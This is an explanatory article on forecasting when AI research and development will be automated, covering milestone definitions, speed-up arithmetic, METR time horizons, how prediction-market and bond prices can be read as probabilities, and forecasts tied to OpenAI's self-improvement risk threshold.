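# Forecasting when AI research will be automated: prediction markets, expert panels and their record

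## What counts as automating AI research, and how forecasts of it are made and scored

AI R&D automation is the share of AI research and development that AI systems do in place of people. The companies that build the most capable models already use them for much of their programming, and several intend to hand over the research as well. Forecasts of whether and when this will happen come from prediction markets, expert panels, quantitative models and company leaders. The date is of interest because, if AI systems do the work of improving AI systems, each improvement could bring the next one sooner.

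### The work of AI research

In a typical piece of AI research, a researcher picks one guess out of many, such as that a different mix of training data will make a model better at mathematics. The researcher then designs an experiment to test it, writes and debugs the code, runs it on a cluster of specialised chips, and uses the results to form the next guess. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides this cycle into four stages: finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments (including the code and datasets), running them, and analysing the results. Running a small experiment may only require starting a program, but a large training run is spread over many machines, and the people monitoring it rely on rules of thumb and step in when something fails.

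AI companies split AI research between two jobs, described in *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprises and decide which ideas get computing time. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, fix bugs and build datasets. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes much the same distinction between engineering and research.

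So far AI has helped most with engineering. Toner and colleagues rank the tasks of AI research roughly by how hard they look to automate. From easiest to hardest, these are software and hardware engineering, conducting experiments, ideation, and strategy and leadership (setting directions and running whole research programmes). At the time of writing, they knew of no benchmark, or standard test, for the last two. Forecasters therefore have plenty of data on engineering but very little on ideation and leadership, which AI must also be able to do before people are no longer needed.

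There is no settled list of the tasks that make up AI research. Toner and colleagues count designing and manufacturing better chips as AI R&D, while many forecasts cover only software. The list also changes as automation proceeds, because people who no longer have to write code may check AI-run experiments instead. In one scenario from the workshop, the "expanding pie", research speeds up but continues to require new kinds of work that only people can do. AI could then do nearly everything that researchers did in 2023, but still well under 100% of the research being done by then.

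### Milestones, from assistant to closed loop

The lowest milestone is the assistant. It suggests code, looks things up and drafts analyses while a person directs each step.

The next milestone is the automated coder, an AI system that can fully take over the coding work of a leading AI company while people still decide what to try. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a small forecasting group called AI Futures Project, defines the term with a thought experiment. A leading company, as it is today, loses all its human coders and gives the AI system 5% of its computing power. If the company's project then moves as fast as it would with human coders and no AI, the system is an automated coder.

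An automated researcher makes those decisions too. This requires "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. The AI Futures Model's version of this milestone is the "superhuman AI researcher". It must qualify as an automated coder and, using 1% of the company's computing power, match the taste of a research staff whose members are all as skilled as the company's best researcher.

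Milestones with similar names can have different requirements. In the group's earlier work, a superhuman AI researcher had to match what the company's best researchers could do if they were 30 times faster and 30 times more numerous. The newer definition drops both multiples. The earlier "superhuman coder" also had to meet a stricter efficiency requirement than today's automated coder. Two forecasts made a year apart can differ because the definition changed, even if no forecaster changed their mind.

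The last milestone is recursive self-improvement (RSI) in the strict sense, in which AI systems choose the problem, do the work, test the result and use it to build their successors, all without people. In a note on the economics of RSI, two researchers at the evaluation nonprofit METR complain that the term's usage varies a great deal (METR, 2026). Everyone who uses it means some feedback from what models can do to how models improve. Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk count any such feedback as RSI. Nathan Lambert requires feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth, and Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic require full autonomy. By the loosest definition RSI has already begun, so a forecast of "RSI by 2028" means little unless the forecaster says which definition applies.

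The research group Epoch AI rates AI's role in research on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The scale applies to individual pieces of work, so a company can be at AL4 for some of its research and at AL2 for the rest.

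The idea behind the last milestone is older than these definitions. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an "ultra-intelligent machine" could design still better machines. He expected this to lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, quotes his argument.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define an intelligence explosion more measurably, as AI-driven acceleration that packs years of advances into months or less. In a software intelligence explosion, automated research on software produces this acceleration without more chips. This variant gets most of the attention because a company can use a better model for research almost at once, whereas new chips have to be manufactured first. Full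 automation does not guarantee either kind of explosion, because ideas may get harder to find faster than AI researchers get better at finding them. The quantitative models use equations to approximate these two rates.

### Share and speed

AI R&D acceleration, or uplift, is how many times faster research goes with AI help than without it. People often confuse it with the share of research work that is automated, but the two can differ greatly.

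Suppose a project takes 100 days of work. AI does 26 of those days' work in no time at all, and the rest takes as long as before. The project now takes 74 days, and 100/74 is about 1.35. In general, if AI does a share *s* of the work instantly and nothing else changes,

speed-up = 1/(1 − *s*).

Automating 90% of the work makes the whole process 10 times as fast. Computer scientists call the principle behind this Amdahl's law, which is that the parts of a process that haven't been sped up eventually limit its overall speed. Automating the first half of the work only doubles the speed, while going from 90% to 99% raises it from 10 times the original to 100 times.

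The assumption that automated tasks take no time is generous. If each task still takes 1/*k* of the old time, because someone has to write the instructions and check the result, the speed-up falls to 1/((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*). The 26% in the example is the share of its AI R&D that Anthropic reported at the "leads" level for August 2026, and at that level a person still supervises. If supervision took a quarter of the time that the work used to take, the speed-up would be 1.24 instead of 1.35. The correction is much larger at high shares. With the same quarter left over, 90% automation yields a speed-up of about 3, and 100% yields only 4.

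The formula can also err on the low side, because it treats the remaining work as a strict bottleneck. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose conclusions some colleagues dispute, tests this against Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, which doesn't mean they did eight times as much research. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding. If every advance needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even infinitely fast coding could only double both research output and the amount of code. Contributors merged eight times as much, so code must partly replace other work. For example, a researcher might run ten variants of an experiment instead of thinking carefully about which one to run.

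Kwa therefore uses the Cobb–Douglas production function, a standard form in economics, in which research output grows with the quantity of code raised to the power of coding's share of time. That gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times the output per researcher. This estimate depends on the count of lines, which may overstate the gain in useful code. AI may write longer code for the same function, and people may produce code of little use because producing it has become easy or fun. Correcting for length alone lowers some of Kwa's estimates to around 2. Kwa settles on roughly 2.5.

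All of this concerns the output of people. AI progress also depends on computing power, because ideas need testing and experiments occupy chips. An automated coder can prepare a hundred experiments in an afternoon, but the company still has the same number of chips to run them on. Kwa takes over a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research:

speed-up of AI progress = (speed-up of labour)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45.

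If computing power stays fixed, researchers who get 2.83 times as much done make progress only 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace of progress takes about 3.5 times the labour. The table shows the results of both formulas for four shares.

| Share of work AI does | Speed-up of labour, AI takes no time | Speed-up of labour, a quarter of the old time remains | Speed-up of AI progress, AI takes no time, computing power fixed |
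|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 | 1.24 | 1.18 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| 99% | 100 | 3.9 | 12.6 |

The exponents are judgements rather than measurements. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that doubling progress would need about five times the labour, which implies that computing power is a tighter constraint. How tight it is depends on whether small experiments show what will work in the largest models, which nobody outside the companies knows well. Chan, Winter and colleagues call the evidence on this mixed.

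People who report feeling several times more productive may be finishing tasks faster, or finishing more tasks of lower value, so METR (2026) asked about "speed" and "value" separately in a survey of AI use at work. Forecasting personal productivity is also different from forecasting overall speed, and the gap between the two can be large. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic staff who used its best internal model put their own productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, while the company's benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. The two numbers have different baselines, since the company was already using AI before that October.

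### Time horizon

Many forecasts of the automated coder start from an AI system's time horizon, a measure introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that the system completes with a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of software tasks and times them. It then runs the AI system on the same tasks, fits a curve that gives the chance of success for each task length, and reads the horizons from the curve. The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon because AI systems succeed more often on short tasks. The paper reported a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 model and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

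The hours in a two-hour horizon describe a task's difficulty, measured by how long it takes an expert, and the AI usually finishes much sooner. Success varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

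METR's time horizons compare AI with people new to a project, such as freelancers, rather than engineers who have known the code for years. The tasks have clear instructions and automatic marking, and AI does worse on messier ones. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. To predict from these horizons when an automated coder will arrive, a forecaster has to guess how long a horizon would be enough, and that guess can move the predicted date by years.

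### How forecasters put the question

Most prediction platforms rely on binary questions, which resolve to yes or no. A usable question names an event and a deadline and has resolution criteria, the written rules for settling it. These rules matter more than the question's title. Kalshi, an American betting exchange, runs weekly markets on which AI is best. It settles them by the rankings of Arena, a site where users vote on competing models' answers, so traders are forecasting Arena votes. In an essay on prediction markets in Asterisk (2026), a former technology chief of the forecasting site Metaculus objects that AI experts do not regard Arena as a credible measure of quality.

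Resolution rules for research automation are hard to write. The AI Futures Project's definition of an automated coder depends on what would happen if a company removed its programmers, which no company is likely to try. Question writers therefore have to use something observable, such as a statement in a company's risk report, a benchmark score or a named judge's verdict. Each of these can fail to match the event that people care about. For example, a company might reach the milestone without announcing it, or announce it under a looser definition.

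A forecast for a single deadline gives little information about timing, so question writers often build a date ladder, a set of linked questions giving the chance that an event happens before each of several dates. For example, if a ladder gives 10% before 2027, 30% before 2028 and 50% before 2030, the event has a 20% chance of happening during 2027 and a 50% chance of happening in 2030 or later, or never. The median date is the start of 2030. The chances should never fall from one date to the next, because an event that happens before 2027 also happens before 2028. When market prices break this rule, at least one of them is wrong, and a trader can profit by buying "yes" on the later date and "no" on the earlier one.

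### Markets and forecasting sites

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if the answer to a question is yes. If a contract that pays $1 costs 30 cents, people often take the price to mean a 30% chance of yes. But fees, thin trading and the cost of tying up money for years can all make the price differ from what anyone actually believes.

Polymarket and Kalshi are real-money prediction markets with a combined volume of billions of dollars a month in 2026, but little of it concerns AI. According to the *Asterisk* essay, sport makes up roughly 90% of Kalshi's volume, and sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections make up over 80% of Polymarket's. The essay counts only dozens of AI markets, worth $25 million in all, on questions such as which company will have the top model on a given date.

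Manifold is a play-money market whose currency, mana (Ṁ), has no cash value. Its users can write their own questions, which neither real-money platform allows, so it has markets on far more specialised subjects. However, a question may have only a handful of traders, and the user who wrote it normally also decides how it resolves.

On Metaculus, which is not a market, forecasters enter a probability or a range of dates and can revise it as often as they like. The site combines their entries into a community forecast and scores each person once the answer is known. Forecasters don't need a counterparty and risk only their score, so answering a question about 2040 doesn't tie up their money for years.

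### Scoring

The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 20% forecast scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the event happens and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if it does not. A 50% forecast always scores 0.25.

Because the error is squared, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If the true chance is 20%, a forecast of 20% has an expected score of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16, where lower is better. A forecast of 0% has an expected score of 0.20, and a forecast of 50% has 0.25. A single result still proves little, because events given a 20% chance should happen one time in five. Only an average over many questions separates skill from luck, and averages are comparable only when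 the questions were about equally hard, since a site with mostly near-certain questions will have excellent scores.

Organisers of forecasting tournaments use records of this kind to identify superforecasters, generalists whose past forecasts were unusually accurate. The psychologist Philip Tetlock popularised the term through tournaments for the American intelligence services. Most questions in those tournaments were about world events and resolved within about a year, so a superforecaster's record is direct evidence of skill at short-range forecasting but much weaker evidence of skill at forecasting a technology ten years ahead. A forecast that AI will automate its own research by 2035 has no Brier score yet, and for now only forecasts on the subject with near deadlines can be scored.

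## How far a market price can be read as a probability

Long-range forecasts of research automation can't be scored yet, so the case for trusting a market's price on it rests on how traders arrive at that price. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that prices combine knowledge scattered among many people. On a prediction market, traders who think a 30-cent contract is worth more buy it and push the price up, while those who think it is worth less sell and push the price down. Traders who are often right may also grow richer and so have more influence on the price. Where the price settles depends on how much money each trader stakes, which this argument doesn't specify.

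### Prices and average beliefs

Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, works out the price for a simple case in which traders care only about expected profit, no trader can move the price alone, and traders' budgets are unrelated to their beliefs. Traders who think the event is more likely than the price implies then put their whole budget on "yes", and everyone else puts theirs on "no".

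Suppose 100 such traders have $1 each, and "yes" costs 30 cents and "no" 70 cents. Every "yes" contract needs a "no" contract on the other side, so the two groups must buy equal numbers. This happens only if 30 traders bet on "yes" and 70 on "no", because $30 buys 100 "yes" contracts and $70 buys 100 "no" contracts. A price of 30 cents therefore means that 30% of traders put the chance above 30%.

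The traders' average belief could be very different from the 30% price. If the 70 people betting on "no" think the event almost impossible and the other 30 give it a chance just above 30%, the average is about 9%. If the 70 give it a chance just below 30% and the 30 are almost certain of it, the average is about 51%. In general, at a price *p* the average belief can be anywhere from *p*² to 2*p* − *p*². Manski's example is a contract on Saddam Hussein's removal from power by June 2003, which cost 75 cents in October 2002. That price was compatible with average beliefs from 56% to 94%.

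Real traders rarely stake everything on a small disagreement, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, build their reply to Manski on this. They start with traders who have logarithmic utility, meaning that each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of satisfaction. Such a trader buys

number of contracts = wealth × (belief − price) / (price × (1 − price)).

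A trader who has $100 and believes the probability is 37% buys 33 contracts at 30 cents each, for $10. If the trader believed it was 44%, they would buy twice as many. Because purchases grow in proportion to the gap between belief and price, buying and selling balance exactly when the price equals the average belief, weighted by wealth. Under other common attitudes to risk, the price is usually within about a percentage point of the average if beliefs differ by no more than about ten points. Wolfers and Zitzewitz also found that prices on American football games were close to the average of the probabilities stated by about 1,320 contestants per game. They conclude that Manski's example is a worst case.

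Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) points out that the price could also be a good forecast without matching traders' average belief. Manski suggests asking people for their probabilities directly and rewarding accuracy with a scoring rule, but does not test whether this predicts events better than market prices do.

The reply is weakest for this kind of question. Wolfers and Zitzewitz warn that prices are less reliable near $0 or $1, when beliefs are widely spread, or when something restricts trading. Beliefs about RSI are very widely spread, since some people expect it within a few years and others doubt it will ever happen. The contracts with the earliest deadlines also tend to have low prices, and small errors matter most at low prices.

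In a market with few traders, weighting opinions by wealth also lets one rich trader move the price a long way. Suppose nine people with $100 each put the chance of an event at 10%, and a tenth, with $900, puts it at 70%. If they trade according to the formula above, the price is 40 cents, although the average of their estimates is 16%. The price would be the same whether the tenth trader was unusually well informed or just rich.

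A thinly traded price is probably noisy rather than consistently too high or too low. *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013) studied 1,787 markets on the exchange Intrade, excluding those with almost no trades. Trading volume had no significant effect on calibration, which is how closely prices matched the share of events that happened.

### Money locked up for years

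The wait for a payout introduces a consistent error. Suppose a trader believes that an event has a 60% chance of happening, a contract pays $1 in four years if it does, and the trader could earn 5% a year elsewhere. The contract's expected payoff is 60 cents, but 49 cents invested at 5% would also grow to 60 cents in four years (0.60/1.05⁴ ≈ 0.49). The trader therefore buys only below about 49 cents, and doesn't buy at 55 cents despite thinking the event is more than 55% likely.

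The same trader won't bet on "no" at that price either. A 40% chance of $1 in four years is worth about 33 cents today, so the trader buys "no" only when "yes" costs more than about 67 cents. Between 49 and 67 cents, the trader does nothing. Page and Clemen derive the general rule. If a dollar invested elsewhere grows to *b* dollars by the payout date, someone who thinks the probability of "yes" is *q* buys "yes" only below *q*/*b* and buys "no" only when the price of "yes" is above 1 − (1 − *q*)/*b*. The table applies this rule at 5% a year, with prices in cents per "yes" contract.

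| Years to payout | 60% belief: buys "yes" below | 60% belief: buys "no" above | 10% belief: buys "yes" below | 10% belief: buys "no" above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.1 | 61.9 | 9.5 | 14.3 |
| 2 | 54.4 | 63.7 | 9.1 | 18.4 |
| 4 | 49.4 | 67.1 | 8.2 | 26.0 |
| 10 | 36.8 | 75.4 | 6.1 | 44.7 |

Market prices tend to overstate the probability of unlikely events. Even if everyone agrees that something has a 10% chance of happening within four years, a price of 20 cents can persist, because a trader who wants to correct it must put up 80 cents for an expected 90 cents, a return of only 3% a year. The problem is worse for questions of the form "before 2031", because people who bet on "no" must always wait for the deadline, while those who bet on "yes" may collect as soon as the event happens.

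Page and Clemen show that under fairly general conditions these gaps push prices towards 50 cents, and the Intrade data fit this. Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time. The bias was larger in political markets, where the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. It was also larger for prices more than 100 days before the contract expired. None of the markets lasted more than 649 days, so applying the result to contracts that run for four or ten years is an extrapolation. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) describes the wider research on calibration as broadly positive but mixed.

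One remedy is to pay interest on the money traders have staked. Kalshi has done this since October 2024 and Polymarket since September 2025, according to *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026). In the four-year example, interest of 4% a year on the contract's value would raise the most the trader would pay from 49 cents to about 57 cents, assuming the price stays steady.

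No long contract that began under the new rules has resolved yet, so Maresca tested the remedy, paying interest, in simulated markets with language models as traders. Moving the payout from four days to two years shifted prices by only 0.72 percentage points, while earlier theory predicted roughly 6. Interest removed about 83% of the loss in accuracy and raised the share of wealth traders put into the market from 17% to 62%. But language models tend to trade more rationally than people, so human markets may have a larger bias. Page and Clemen still found the bias on Intrade, even though it paid interest on balances above $20,000.

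Play-money markets have the same problem, because traders who stake mana on a question about 2035 give up the profit they could have earned on questions that resolve next month.

### Payoffs in a changed world

Discounting affects the price of a contract on any distant event, but AI self-improvement could also change what money is worth. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, discuss two extreme cases. After human extinction, nobody would be left to collect a payment, and in an economy where everyone can have whatever they want, an extra dollar would be useless.

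Their argument concerns bonds, but it applies more strongly to a contract that pays out only if the transforming event happens. Suppose a trader gives RSI a 30% chance and expects money to become worthless in half of those cases. There is then a 15% chance that "yes" pays money worth having and a 70% chance that "no" does. Ignoring discounting, the most the trader will pay for "yes" is 15/85 of a dollar, or about 18 cents. If the trader instead expected money to become worthless in nine out of ten RSI cases, the limit would be 3/73, or about 4 cents. In effect, the price measures the probability of the event given that money keeps its value.

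The bias can also push the price too high. Wolfers and Zitzewitz assume in their basic model that the event affects traders' wealth only through their bets, which is doubtful for a programmer who expects automation to cut their salary. They might buy "yes" as insurance. If a dollar is worth twice as much to them after the event as without it, and they put the event's probability at 30%, they should be willing to pay up to 60/130 of a dollar, or about 46 cents. How much these biases matter depends on the milestone. Money could keep its usual value for at least a while after an automated coder arrives, whereas strict RSI might soon be followed by an intelligence explosion that changes what money is worth.

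Uncertain resolution causes a different error. Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening. If it happens, the question resolves to "yes" 70% of the time, because some cases go unannounced. If it doesn't happen, the question still resolves to "yes" 5% of the time, because a company's loose statement meets the written criteria. The fair price of a $1 contract is 0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.05, or about 8 cents, and more than half of that comes from the false "yes". For unlikely events, loose resolution criteria can therefore affect the price more than traders' views about AI do.

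### From a ladder of prices to a single year

The prices on a date ladder also imply a probability for each year. The ladder below is invented, with prices that traders might have set at the start of 2027, and all its questions have the same resolution criteria.

| Period | Price of "happens by the end of this period" | Chance that it happens in this period | Chance in this period if it has not happened before |
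|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 12 cents | 12% | 12% |
| 2028 | 28 cents | 16% | 18% |
| 2029 | 46 cents | 18% | 25% |
| 2030 | 55 cents | 9% | 17% |
| After 2030, or never | – | 45% | – |

Subtracting each price from the next gives the third column. The fourth also takes into account that the event may already have happened:

chance in the period, if it has not happened before = (later price − earlier price) / (1 − earlier price).

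If a contract for "by the end of 2028" trades at 28 cents and one for "by the end of 2029" trades at 46 cents, the implied probability that the event happens in 2029, given that it has not happened earlier, is (0.46 − 0.28)/(1 − 0.28), or 25%. If 2027 and 2028 pass without the event and traders learn nothing else relevant, the 2029 contract should fall from 46 cents to 25 cents. Someone who sees only the fall might conclude that traders have become more sceptical, although their view of 2029 has not changed.

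Errors grow when one price is subtracted from another. If every price on the ladder could be 3 cents too high or too low, the 9% for 2030 could be anything from 3% to 15%. Discounting adds to the uncertainty. If contracts pay out at the end of each period, traders want a return of 5% a year, and each price is the most that buyers of "yes" will pay, the ladder implies that those buyers see a 32% chance of the event in 2029 if it has not happened earlier. If each price is instead the point at which people start to bet on "no", the same ladder implies 21%, and the prices alone do not show which group set them.

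### Bond yields and expectations of explosive growth

The government bond market avoids some of these difficulties because it is enormous, professional investors trade in it every day, and some bonds run for 30 years or more. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that investors would push up the real (after-inflation) interest rate if they expected AI either to raise world economic growth above 30% a year or to cause human extinction.

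People who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save now, and people who expect to be dead have no reason to save at all. In both cases borrowers must offer higher interest to attract savings. A textbook formula called the Ramsey rule summarises this, here with a term for the risk of extinction:

real interest rate = impatience + yearly chance of extinction + γ × growth of consumption,

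where γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With impatience of 1% a year, γ of 1 and no risk of extinction, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. With growth of 2% and a yearly extinction risk of 5%, the rate is 8%. Share prices are harder to interpret, because extinction would lower them while faster growth could move them either way.

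Real rates have been far below such levels. Halperin put the US 30-year real rate at 2.75% in an interview recorded on 31 March 2026 (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). This was the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms. In an online essay that preceded the paper, Chow and colleagues concluded from low long-term rates that either transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or markets are badly underestimating it.

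A low rate is good evidence against confident expectations of this kind, but weak evidence against moderate ones. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that money will be worthless by the time a 30-year bond matures. The bond should cost 10% less, which adds only about 0.35 percentage points to its yearly yield over 30 years. A 50% chance would add about 2.3 points. By comparison, long-term rates rose by about 3.5 points after their pandemic low, and Halperin thinks this rise was probably due to monetary policy. Halperin also says that growth of 5% a year, which is very fast by recent standards, would be hard to detect in interest rates.

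There are also objections to the theory. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect of economic growth on rates depends on the kind of growth. As Andrews and Farboodi note, growth that brings a wider variety of goods could leave real rates flat or even lower them. For example, people who expect AI to bring medicines that money cannot buy today have a reason to save for them.

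If the theory is right, news of faster AI progress should raise yields. Andrews and Farboodi compared US government bond yields before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks after a release. To test whether this could be chance, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. Within 15 trading days either side of the date, and after correcting for the number of bonds tested, changes as extreme as the real ones appeared about 4% of the time. Within 30 days either side, the figure was 13%, so the longer-lasting fall is less certain.

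They then divided the releases by whether Metaculus forecasters had moved their median date for general AI earlier or later around the time of each one. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner, and did not change significantly around the other 13. This difference makes it more likely that investors were reacting to AI progress and not to some unrelated event, although other news could still have affected both groups.

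In the simplest economic model, lower yields mean that investors expect slower growth or think extreme outcomes less likely. For this to explain the results, each release would have had to lower expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to about 1.5 points for growth or 3 points for extreme outcomes. Andrews and Farboodi find these numbers surprisingly large and consider other explanations. AI might enrich shareholders while the people who buy safe bonds expect to lose income, or it might enrich people who save most of their gains. Either would increase demand for bonds even if investors expected the economy to grow faster.

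Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that falling yields are good news about growth. When the economy grows faster, tax revenue rises much more than spending, so the government can more easily repay its debt. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would make US government debt worth $1.3 trillion more. Andrews and Farboodi reply that the cost of insuring against a US default should then have fallen too, but they found no clear pattern of that kind.

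Yields may also depend on who gains from a model. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) applied the same approach to "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. According to Andrews and Farboodi, it found that yields rose around releases of open-weight models and fell around releases of closed ones. If yields measured only AI progress, their direction should not depend on whether a model was open or closed.

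These movements would not give a forecast of AI R&D automation even if economists agreed on how to interpret them. The Metaculus question behind the split requires a single system that can pass a demanding Turing test, control robots and do well on tests of knowledge, but the system doesn't have to do AI research. The theory of Chow and colleagues concerns growth and extinction, which could follow research automation by decades or happen without it. A company could automate all of its research in 2028 and, if chips remained scarce or new ideas became harder to find, the economy might keep growing at 3% a year and bond yields might barely move.

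## Market questions settled by an AI company's own risk report

Questions about when AI will do AI research can borrow a definition from an AI company. This tracks the subject much more closely than government bond yields, which depend on too many other things to reveal much about it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each have a safety framework with capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards once the company reports that a model has reached them. All three have set thresholds for AI research, and forecasters on Metaculus and Manifold have estimated when each company will report that a model has crossed one. Resolving such a question only requires reading the company's reports. On 17 November 2026 OpenAI reported that a model had crossed the lower of its two thresholds, so the forecasts for that threshold can now be checked.

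### OpenAI's definitions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers abilities that could lead to "severe harm", which the company defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Version 2, from 15 April 2025, has a category for AI self-improvement, the ability of an AI system to speed up AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable.

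A model counts as "High" in this category if it adds as much to OpenAI's research, compared with 2024, as giving each researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would. People would still direct the work, so a model could be High without being an automated coder.

OpenAI uses "Critical" to mean fully automated AI R&D and would accept either of two signs of it. One is an AI agent that is a superhuman research scientist. The other is a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement, such as from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI's example is a generation in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

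Growth in computing power would make the cause of this faster pace hard to identify. Under the rule of thumb that Kwa takes from Greenblatt, progress at five times the 2024 pace needs about 19 times the labour if computing power has not grown, but only about 6 times if it has quadrupled. Because the model has to cause the improvement, OpenAI would need to judge how much of the faster pace came from the model rather than from extra chips.

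### What forecasters expected in 2025

On 1 July 2025, Metaculus opened a question on both thresholds, *When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved ...* (2025). On 1 October 2025 it had 42 forecasters, whose median dates were 7 April 2029 for High and October 2032 for Critical. Later that autumn, with 45 forecasters, Metaculus showed 16 December 2028 for High and September 2031 for Critical.

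A Manifold user created the market *When will an OpenAI model achieve a High risk level on AI Self-improvement?*, which has a series of deadlines and settles "as reported by OpenAI". In September 2025 the prices, from the earliest deadline to the latest, were 16% ("Before H1 2026"), 20%, 31%, 43%, 46%, 59%, 63%, 66%, 69% and 72% ("Before H2 2030"). Only three people had traded, with Ṁ870 behind all the deadlines combined.

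Those prices rise unevenly, implying a 3% chance that the report comes between the "H2 2027" and "H1 2028" deadlines and a 13% chance that it comes in the following six months. The jump has no obvious explanation except that a few small trades set the prices.

By December 2025 Manifold's prices had not moved. If "Before H1 2026" meant before 1 January, the price still implied a 16% chance of an event that had less than a month left to happen. Anyone who thought it almost impossible could have bought "no" at 84 and earned 19% within weeks. Nobody did, so these prices are better read as the opinions of three people in the summer or autumn of 2025 than as an up-to-date forecast.

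### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI publishes its ratings in system cards, reports on a model's abilities and risks that accompany its release. In the first card under version 2 of the framework, OpenAI placed its o3 and o4-mini models below High on self-improvement. It also placed three models below High in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026), and its new flagship in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, was the first model rated High. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, launched with it, stayed below the threshold.

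The evidence comes mainly from five tests. In the one closest to daily research, the model has to find the causes of 41 real bugs in OpenAI's experiments, which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41, which is below the score that OpenAI treats as a sign of High ability. In another test, the model has to write fast low-level programs for OpenAI's own chips. In a third, it has five hours and one chip to improve an existing language model, and the fourth consists of 72 machine-learning competitions.

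The remaining test, NanoGPT, measures how much a model can shorten the training of a small language model on a single chip:

score = (original training time − new training time) / original training time.

The best human solution scores 72.38%, which means that training takes about 28% of the original time. OpenAI cautions that success on such a small training run does not show an ability to design and operate one at the largest scale.

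In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the November card, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calls the new model's NanoGPT result a huge jump but notes that some other scores fell. He does not think the five tests give a great picture by themselves, but considers them good enough in combination with OpenAI's experience of using the model internally. That experience matters because the threshold concerns the model's impact on every researcher at the company, which none of the five tests measures. OpenAI has to judge what the test scores imply about the model's usefulness as an assistant. The judgement may have been close. On OpenAI's version of a general capability index, GPT-6.2 Astra was only slightly ahead of GPT-6.2 Sol, although other tests showed substantial differences.

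OpenAI described GPT-6.2 Astra as its "first externally released model" to meet the threshold. An internal model could have met it earlier, though the wording doesn't imply that one did. The candidates include GPT-6.1 Astra, whose planned release OpenAI abandoned over safety concerns, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. OpenAI had also announced an "automated research intern" in early September, according to Fortune (2026), within days of rating GPT-6 Astra below High. The announcement is weak evidence that a model met the threshold earlier, because an intern can be useful without matching a mid-career engineer.

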